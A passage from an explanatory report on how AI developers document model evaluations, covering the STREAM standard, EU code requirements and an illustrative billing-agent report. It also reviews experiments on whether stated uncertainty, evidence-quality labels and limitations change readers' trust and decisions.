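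The code also requires a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the risk assessment, taking into account, for example, how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer that relied on replayed conversations could use OpenAI's median error, a factor of 1.5, to decide how far below the acceptable limit its forecast should be.

These reports also go out of date, so the developer has to update one if serious incidents occur, if the model's abilities or uses change materially, or if new findings undermine the tests' relevance to real use. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

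The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, but the public may get only a summary. The chapter also applies to models, not to the systems other companies build with them, so it does not require the broadband company to write a report on its billing agent.

### How published reports measure up

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess the developers' spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria that applied, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any. No report gave a sample question, fully described how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or stated what concrete results would have changed its conclusions.

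Most individual tests were documented less fully than this combined record suggests. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. For the virology test, Google gave intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Google's chart compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to it, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the other three.

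All three reports came out before STREAM, so the developers weren't ignoring a standard they knew about. All three researchers helped write STREAM. But they chose these reports for being among the most detailed available, so other developers' reports from that time were probably less detailed. Reports on current models may be better or worse.

Reuel and colleagues looked at far more results, about 102,000, in much less depth. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or maximum answer length. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none.

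Their figure for documentation is harder to interpret. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the desired information, or three of 28 fields. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record in the database that supplies much of this information. For the rest, the software may have missed details that the benchmarks' makers published. The missing settings are better evidence of poor reporting, although automatic collection could have lost some of those too.

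Academic papers often omit uncertainty as well. Wilson and colleagues examined 28 sets of results from studies of fairness in AI hiring tools. Of these, 21 (75%) gave only single figures, with no interval or other measure of variation. Four gave such a measure for every result. Without one, an employer can't tell whether a difference between two tools is real or due to chance.

### Redactions and outside assessors

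A developer can let outsiders check what it won't publish, but readers then depend on what those outsiders are allowed to report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found public reporting on such checks inconsistent. Developers' reports often mention outside evaluators without describing their methods, and sometimes without naming them. The paper cites analyses suggesting that reporting has worsened over time, but Reed and colleagues had the impression that developers' reports were becoming more detailed.

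*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that some assessors, such as METR, and some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish further details of particular evaluations. Those details should include the terms of access. If an assessor reports no serious problem, readers need to know whether it examined everything or only the part it had agreed to examine.

Redaction also means that readers who see only the conclusion have to rely largely on the assessor's judgment, while an assessor who has seen the measurements can rely on them.

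The EU code deals with part of this problem, at least for the AI Office. A developer must describe in its report the access and resources its outside evaluators had, unless the evaluators send that information themselves. It must also explain why it chose those evaluators and provide any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality allows. If it used no outside evaluator, it must justify that decision.

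The code also requires developers to give some outside evaluators access after release and not to retaliate for their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. It normally bars developers from delaying publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

### Objections to fuller reports

Developers often write these reports quickly, just before a release, and a longer form takes more time. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. They also supply a three-page template. Some of the missing facts, such as the number of questions in a test, are already in the benchmark's paper. Other items are expensive, especially a comparison with human experts, but STREAM allows a report to omit it if the report gives a reasoned explanation and offers another point of comparison. Palia and colleagues suggest matching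 the level of detail to how serious and reversible the decision's consequences are. An agent that drafts replies for staff to check needs a less detailed report than one that can move money.

Security is a stronger objection, since a sample question about modifying a pathogen could be dangerous. STREAM lets developers black out the dangerous parts, or omit them if an independent body sees the material and confirms the relevant facts in the report. The reader then has to trust that body, which is still better than trusting the developer alone.

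The same arrangement can protect commercial secrets, such as a prompting technique that rivals would like to copy. But developers can abuse it, because they usually decide what counts as secret. Palia and colleagues want the report to justify each omission and state how it limits outside scrutiny. If a safety claim rests mainly on hidden material, the public version should mark the claim as one readers can't check.

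A company could also complete every field and still mislead people. McCaslin and colleagues admit that a report can meet their standard while describing a badly flawed test, because the standard covers only the reporting. To discourage empty answers, they ask for specific facts, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. Palia and colleagues warn of "compliance theater" if companies reward staff for finishing the form. They want important statements to link to evidence a reviewer can inspect, and a named person to accept the remaining uncertainty. These measures make it easier to spot a report that says little, but someone still has to read it critically.

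Legal exposure is the objection I find hardest to answer. If the company writes that it hasn't tested disputed refunds and launches anyway, a customer's lawyer may use that sentence against it. Leaving the sentence out is also risky, because the company may then have claimed more than it could support. Which risk is greater depends on local law. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but that protection doesn't cover disclosing gaps in testing. Similar wording for evaluation reports would remove one reason for companies to omit what they haven't tested.

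### A report on the billing agent

The broadband company's original report was one line: "The model scores 90% on our billing test." Suppose the company now tests the complete agent on real messages, a third of which are about refunds. The half-page report below, which uses invented figures, replaces that line.

| Item | Billing agent 1.4, report of 14 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the agent may answer billing messages from 11 January without staff reading each reply. The head of customer service decides. |
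| Claim required | It answers at least 90% of messages correctly, both on refunds and on other subjects, and issues a forbidden refund in fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000. |
| System | The supplier's model of 2 November, instructions version 12, accounts lookup, refund tool with a £50 limit. |
| Conditions | 300 messages from November's inbox, drawn at random, one per customer, with a copy of the accounts database; two staff marked each reply. Also 1,000 different simulated conversations with a mocked refund tool; staff checked the final account records. |
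| Results, with 95% intervals | Other subjects: 192 of 200 correct, 96% (92% to 98%). Refunds: 54 of 100 correct, 54% (44% to 64%). Forbidden refunds: none in 1,000 (upper limit 0.3%). |
| Basis of inference | Accuracy: measured on deployment-like cases. Forbidden refunds: extrapolated from simulation. |
| Not established | Whether customers end up paying the right amount; how the agent copes with slow payments; whether software can sort refund messages from others as reliably as staff did. |
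| What would have changed the conclusion | Set on 1 December: an accuracy interval entirely above 90% supports the claim, and one entirely below contradicts it. About 3,000 simulated conversations without a forbidden refund would have supported the refund limit in simulation. |
| Verdict | Other subjects: supported. Refund accuracy: contradicted. Forbidden refunds: insufficient evidence. |
| Action | Disconnect the refund tool and send refund messages to staff. Staff approve all other replies until they have checked the sorting software on 500 live messages. |
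| Expires | 30 June 2027, or sooner if the model, instructions or tariffs change, or if accuracy in a monthly check of 200 replies falls below 90%. |

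## Whether stated uncertainty and limitations help decision-makers

The half-page report on the billing agent takes far longer to write than "The model scores 90% on our billing test." The extra work pays off only if it helps the head of customer service decide. Researchers in several fields have tested something similar by giving people different versions of the same information, but they don't all measure the same kind of help. Take one line of the report: no forbidden refunds in 1,000 simulated conversations, with an upper limit of 0.3%. That line could be useful in four senses:

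- Understanding: the reader realises that the failure rate may not be zero.
- Trust: the reader believes the figure and the people who produced it.
- A changed decision: the reader disconnects the refund tool, but would have left it on after reading "no failures".
- A better decision: disconnecting the tool really is the right choice, given what refunds and mistakes cost.

A reader can understand a warning but ignore it, or act on it and make a worse decision, so understanding, action and decision quality are separate outcomes. Trust is a fourth, and the hardest to interpret, because a report on weak evidence should lower it.

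### How people use AI evaluations

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they use benchmarks, eight in product, eight in research and three in policy. All three groups used scores to compare models. A very bad score could end a project, which one research engineer called a "hammer blow". A good score was much less decisive. Researchers could publish if they beat the previous best, but people in product and policy mostly treated benchmarks as a rough guide, or what Koyejo calls a compass. They wanted tests on their own tasks, and often trials with real users, before they would rely on a model.

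Even the veto may be weaker than it sounds. A software developer in the same study had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide against launching one, because of a benchmark. The study also relies on people's own accounts of their decisions. The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts, recommendations and social media. People who simply buy the model at the top of the leaderboard are probably less likely to volunteer for an hour-long interview about benchmarks, so the study may underrepresent them.

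A longer report is also useful only if people read it. Developers often publish a model card, a standard summary of a model's uses, performance and limits. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), one interviewee wondered how many people would read through all of that while doing their jobs. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) describes a field experiment that added detailed cards, averaging about 600 words, to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The experiment measured how much people used the models, and the researchers wanted a larger sample before drawing firm conclusions. Even a clear rise in use wouldn't show that people had chosen the right models.

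#### A short card and a long report

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of presenting an AI system's risks and benefits. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each person read a one-page card about one system and a full report about the other, then wrote an email for or against each system. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates in a car park.

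Two of the researchers scored the emails out of 5 without knowing which document each writer had used. Compliance experts averaged 3.59 with the card and 2.31 with the report, and finished about two and a half minutes sooner with the card. Developers and the public improved by similar amounts.

The card and the report had much the same content, so the result is about format and doesn't show whether admitting more uncertainty helps. The marks also didn't depend on choosing correctly, since an email could score 5 whether it supported or opposed the system. The markers wanted a clear recommendation, specific to the system, with arguments about such things as risks, data, benefits and mitigations. The card puts these in separate blocks, which makes them easy to find and mention. The marks are probably closest to a measure of understanding.

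Some participants thought the card was too simple for a complex decision, and one compliance expert preferred the report because it allowed a more thorough analysis. In an earlier test of model cards cited by Bogucka and colleagues, non-experts found the longer versions harder to understand, but the short version slightly lowered their trust in the AI. The billing report's table could serve as the card, with the test records available to anyone who wants to check a line.

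Reuel and colleagues take a similar approach with Evaluation Cards, which have separate views for researchers and policy readers. They refined the software through interviews with about a dozen practitioners. Interviews are useful for learning what readers want, but readers can like a page and still make bad decisions after reading it.

#### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment that varies the uncertainty stated in an AI evaluation report and then measures what a buyer or regulator decides. The closest experiments vary what people learn about an AI system's individual answers.

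*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) examines how closely people's trust in an AI system follows its performance. In the study, 418 UK adults each saw 15 predictions from a system that classifies skin lesions, after one of five introductions. One introduction explained that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion. Only this introduction reliably affected how closely trust followed performance, and only when people rated individual predictions. Which 15 cases a person saw explained much more of the variation. Seeing more cases didn't bring people's trust steadily closer to the system's performance.

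Disclaimers may have little effect on how much readers trust advice. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people rated paragraphs of advice with different disclaimers. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5, and people generally found the advice credible whatever the disclaimer. Yet they rated the disclaimers' influence on them at 3.25 out of 5, so readers may not be good judges of whether a warning affected them.

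*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes a third experiment, in which some people saw a model's answer and others saw the same kind of answer with the model's stated confidence. In all three experiments, the reader decides whether to believe one output, but the head of customer service has to judge thousands of future outputs from a sample. We have to look to other fields for evidence on summaries that support that kind of decision.

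### Ranges and vague warnings

Many experts worry that admitting uncertainty will make people stop trusting them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, some participants read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty" around the estimate and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

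Both additions made people see the number as less certain, but the vague sentence reduced trust much more. Across the four experiments combined, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people behind the number (0.03), while the vague sentence lowered it by 0.21. Using only the word "estimated" didn't make people see the number as uncertain.

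The researchers then repeated the comparison on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was less certain than those who saw only "3.9%" did, but they trusted it about as much.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a follow-up study of 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26 points and also slightly lowered trust in the source. In a second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, the range had no significant effect on trust, while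 the vague statement again lowered trust in the number. This held for both forecasts and current figures.

So a supplier who worries about losing credibility can give an interval and lose little of it. The same result is less comforting for the buyer, because a range of 10% to 34% means that the true figure could be twice the estimate, and a reader planning hospital beds should probably have cared more about that than the participants did. The researchers also measured only trust and how people perceived the number, and didn't ask anyone to plan beds.

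One of the earlier experiments suggests a reason. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people's impression of how uncertain the number was barely changed. They noticed the range, but without context they couldn't tell whether it was wide. A reader of the billing report might likewise react similarly to "87% to 93%" and "85% to 95%". The report can supply that context by putting the requirement next to the interval. A manager who reads "The agent needs 90%, and its accuracy could be as low as 87%" can see what the width means for the decision.

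### Numbers and caution

Security officials have long preferred words such as "likely" to percentages, partly because they fear that numbers make guesses look scientific and encourage rash action. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether they do, using 407 officials, mostly military officers, from two advanced military education programmes. The officials read about proposed operations, such as a raid to rescue hostages who might not be in the building. Some read that it was "likely" the hostages were there, and others that the chance was 65%. They then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

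Giving the officials numbers instead of words did not make them more willing to act. Among the 199 officials in the second programme, support for acting fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among the 208 in the first programme, support for acting fell by only 0.10 on average, which could easily be chance.

The first group read about three kinds of operation with varying odds of success, while the second read only about the hostage rescue with middling odds. On the version that both groups read, the first group's support fell by 0.92, close to the second group's fall. This agreement is encouraging, but that version was one of nine and was singled out after the results were known. Among the 1,458 online participants who answered the same questions, support fell by 0.45 overall, and again fell most for the hostage rescue with middling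 odds. Numbers seem to make people more cautious in some situations, perhaps because some readers take "likely" to mean well over 65%.

This experiment measures whether people decide differently, which is much more informative than measuring trust. But as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show whether the decisions are better, because acting on incomplete information is sometimes the right choice.

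An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a successful launch of the billing agent saves the company £100,000 and a failed one costs £300,000. If the chance of success is p, the expected gain in thousands of pounds is

100 × p − 300 × (1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above 75%. At 65% the company should expect to lose £40,000, so a report that makes its manager more cautious does good. At 85% it should expect to gain £40,000, and the same extra caution does harm. A report that says "likely to succeed" fits both cases. One that states the percentage at least lets the manager tell them apart, provided the percentage is right.

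#### When experts supply the number

That proviso matters most when the number is somebody's judgment. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked people to estimate probabilities themselves, on 35 questions about world affairs whose answers the researchers could check. People who used percentages were more overconfident than those who used words, especially among people who were already poor at the task.

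*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) shows how overconfident decision-makers can be. Nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries estimated the chances that various statements were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. These were quick survey answers, and the officials would presumably take more care over real decisions. But 96% of them would have done better if they had been less certain about every answer.

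Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence, and any company has time to try that. Before relying on the head of billing's range for photographed bills, the company could ask for a few dozen similar ranges for figures it can look up, then count how many contain the true value. If only half do, the reader should know that.

### What the evidence rests on

A percentage doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. The chance of drawing a black card from a shuffled pack is 50%, and a person who knows nothing about an election might also give one of its two candidates a 50% chance. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser use "analytic confidence" to mean how sound an analyst believes the basis of an estimate to be, and they divide it into three parts. Suppose the company's engineers estimate a 60% chance that the agent will stay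 within its limit on forbidden refunds.

- **Reliability of available evidence** is how far the estimate rests on facts about this case, as opposed to what the engineers assumed beforehand. An estimate of 60% after 1,000 simulated conversations is more reliable than the same figure from a hunch.
- **Range of reasonable opinion** is how far informed people could differ. One engineer may say 90% and another 30%.
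- **Responsiveness to new information** is how much the estimate could change if the company kept investigating, given the time and money it has. Another 2,000 simulated conversations might move it a long way by Friday.

The three parts can support different conclusions, and they matter for different choices. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of the search for Osama bin Laden. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad at 95%, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. When President Obama asked about the gap, he learned that the deputy director had become wary of circumstantial evidence after the mistakes over Iraq's weapons. Obama had asked for more information in autumn 2010, but by spring 2011 the agency had run out of practical ways to get any. Waiting had therefore lost most of its value, even though the evidence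 was still circumstantial.

The grades of evidence in the billing report mostly describe the first part. The target of 3,000 simulated conversations gives some idea of the third part, because the manager can see from it what more testing could settle. The report has no line for disagreement among the staff, though STREAM calls for reporting it.

#### Whether officials use the distinctions

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested the three parts of confidence on 223 officials at the US National War College. Each official read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to restrict air travel after a reported terrorist plot. Each scenario gave a probability, followed by one sentence on all three parts. The researchers randomly varied the probability by 15 percentage points and set each part to high or low.

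All three parts affected the officials' answers. Support for acting was higher when the probability was more favourable, when the analysts agreed, and when further study was unlikely to change their view. More reliable evidence also raised it, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Reliability mattered most when the officials judged how hard the decision would be to defend in public.

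Their willingness to wait followed a sensible pattern. The table shows average support for gathering more information, on a seven-point scale.

| | Further study could change the estimate | Further study is unlikely to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

The officials wanted to wait if more study might help, whether or not the analysts agreed. If more study probably wouldn't help, they still hesitated when the analysts disagreed. That hesitation is harder to justify, unless the officials hoped the analysts would talk to each other.

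Ordinary people can also separate the parts. In a second experiment, 1,000 online participants made political forecasts and rated their own confidence in all three ways. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences varied consistently with the question. That supports asking staff to report the parts separately. As with the numbers and words, though, the experiment on officials had no right answers, so it shows that such statements change decisions but not whether they improve them.

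#### Labels for weak evidence

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, showed 2,140 US adults a graphic about how well eye protection prevents the spread of COVID-19. Everyone saw the same figures, but some versions labelled the quality of the evidence "low" and others "high". In the second of two experiments, some people saw no label.

People who saw the quality of the evidence labelled "low" trusted the information less than people who saw no label, by 0.25 standard deviations, and thought eye protection was less effective, by 0.19 standard deviations. The "high" label made no significant difference compared with no label, so readers who were told nothing about the quality of the evidence reacted as if it were good.

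Effects on behaviour were weaker. In one of the two experiments, people who saw the "low" label were slightly less inclined (0.18 standard deviations) to wear eye protection than people who saw the "high" label. Schneider and colleagues see this as an ethical dilemma, because an honest label may discourage people from protecting themselves. But omitting the label misleads people, and those who find out may trust the next report less.

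This result is the most useful one for AI evaluations. The company's original one-line report gave no basis for its 90%. If managers read as these participants did, they would have assumed the basis was sound.

### When a list of limitations changes nothing

Doctors often judge a medical review from its abstract, so reporting guidelines ask authors to put the main limitations there. *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues, 2014) tested whether this affects readers. The researchers wrote limitations sections, with a median length of 27 words, for 30 abstracts that favoured a treatment. 300 clinicians then read one abstract each, half of them with the new section and half without.

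Average confidence in the results, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 4.4 with the section and 4.6 without it, a difference of 0.19 (95% interval −0.37 to 0.74). Confidence in the conclusions and in the treatment's benefit also hardly changed.

The readers were unusually expert. All had published a clinical trial, and about half had written a systematic review, so many could have spotted the weaknesses themselves. In the example that Yavchitz and colleagues print, the added section lists small samples as a limitation, but readers could already see earlier in the abstract that the review covered 286 patients in four trials. The favourable conclusion that followed was unchanged, so a reader could reasonably assume that the authors had taken the limitations into account.

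The study therefore gives no reason to leave limitations out, but it does suggest that a standard sentence before a confident conclusion will have little effect. In the billing report, staff must approve every reply because the question about sorting software is unanswered. This rule stays in place until they have checked that question, and it applies even if a manager skips the limitations.

### Why the results differ

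The studies used different scales, which makes their results seem to disagree more than they do. Dividing each change by the spread of the answers puts the results in the same unit. For the limitations section, the change of 0.19 divided by a spread of about 2.4 gives about 0.08.

| What readers saw in addition | Study | Change in trust or confidence, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | van der Bles and colleagues | −0.15 |
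| Numerical range | Kerr and colleagues | −0.11 |
| "Some uncertainty" | van der Bles and colleagues | −0.55 |
| "Some uncertainty" | Kerr and colleagues | −0.19 |
| "Low" quality of evidence | Schneider and colleagues | −0.25 |
| Limitations section | Yavchitz and colleagues | −0.08 |

The interval around the last figure runs from about −0.31 to 0.15, so a limitations section could lower confidence by as much as the "low" label did. A trial with 300 readers would have a good chance of missing an effect of that size. The trial was large enough to detect a drop of one point out of ten, but too small to distinguish a small effect from no effect.

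The rest of the variation probably has several causes. One is how much interpretation is left to readers. They can use a "low quality" rating as it stands, but when they learn that two trials stopped early, they have to work out how that affects the result. Another is that the vague sentence sets no limit on how wrong the number could be, so people may imagine the worst. That would explain why it reduces trust more than a wide range does.

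What readers already know also matters. Most people have never wondered how accurate the unemployment figure is, so any warning about it is news to them, whereas a clinician who has run trials expects trials to have flaws.

The studies also differed in what they asked people to do. The security officials could choose to wait, and they could use the information about responsiveness to judge whether waiting was worthwhile. Someone reading a news story about unemployment has no decision to make, so researchers can measure little besides trust. Small changes in trust might lead to large changes in decisions if many readers are close to changing their minds, or to no change if few are.

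### How far this carries over to AI

None of these readers was buying or regulating an AI system. The security officials were in the most similar position, since they read a short summary of other people's analysis, and both acting and waiting had downsides. But they spent only minutes on hypothetical cases. A company may take months to choose a supplier, and several people will debate the choice. That longer process could bring out a limitation that one hurried reader missed, or draw attention away from it.

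The source of the information also differs. The experiments on ranges mostly presented official figures, from people with nothing to sell. A buyer may be more suspicious of a supplier, and might read an interval as either a sign of honesty or an excuse made in advance. The product and policy people whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed already doubted that a high score meant a good product, so a stated limitation may confirm what they think. It probably matters more to their manager, who sees one number on a slide.

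Competition between suppliers can also discourage disclosure. Suppose supplier A writes that its safety figure is extrapolated from simulation, while supplier B gives a similar figure and says nothing about its basis. If buyers treat silence as a sign of good evidence, A loses sales by being honest and will probably disclose less in its next report. The broadband company can prevent this by requiring the same lines from every supplier and giving any blank the weakest grade. A regulator could require them from every developer it covers.

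Regulators' technical staff probably resemble the clinicians more than the public. They can see that 50 questions is a small sample, so the report doesn't need to tell them. They would gain more from facts they can't infer, such as how many prompts the developer tried before getting the published score. A senior official who receives a two-page summary may need the plain label instead. These are guesses based on studies of other groups, and they would be easy to test.

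A good test would use AI systems that companies evaluated before launch and then monitored, so the researchers would know which launches went well. Some buyers would see only the headline score and others a full report before deciding whether to launch. The researchers would count the correct decisions or, better, add up the losses from the wrong ones. If buyers decided correctly 65% of the time with the score alone and 75% with the full report, the researchers would need about 330 buyers in each group, each judging one case, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could also test versions of the full report that each leave out one line, to find out whether the interval, the grade of evidence or the limitations made the difference.

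The cases would be harder to find than the buyers. Companies seldom publish both the evaluation and what happened afterwards.

<!-- Editor's note, not for print: the brief asked for weather-forecast experiments that score decision quality. No source on them was supplied, so this section reports none; it should not be read as saying that none exist. -->
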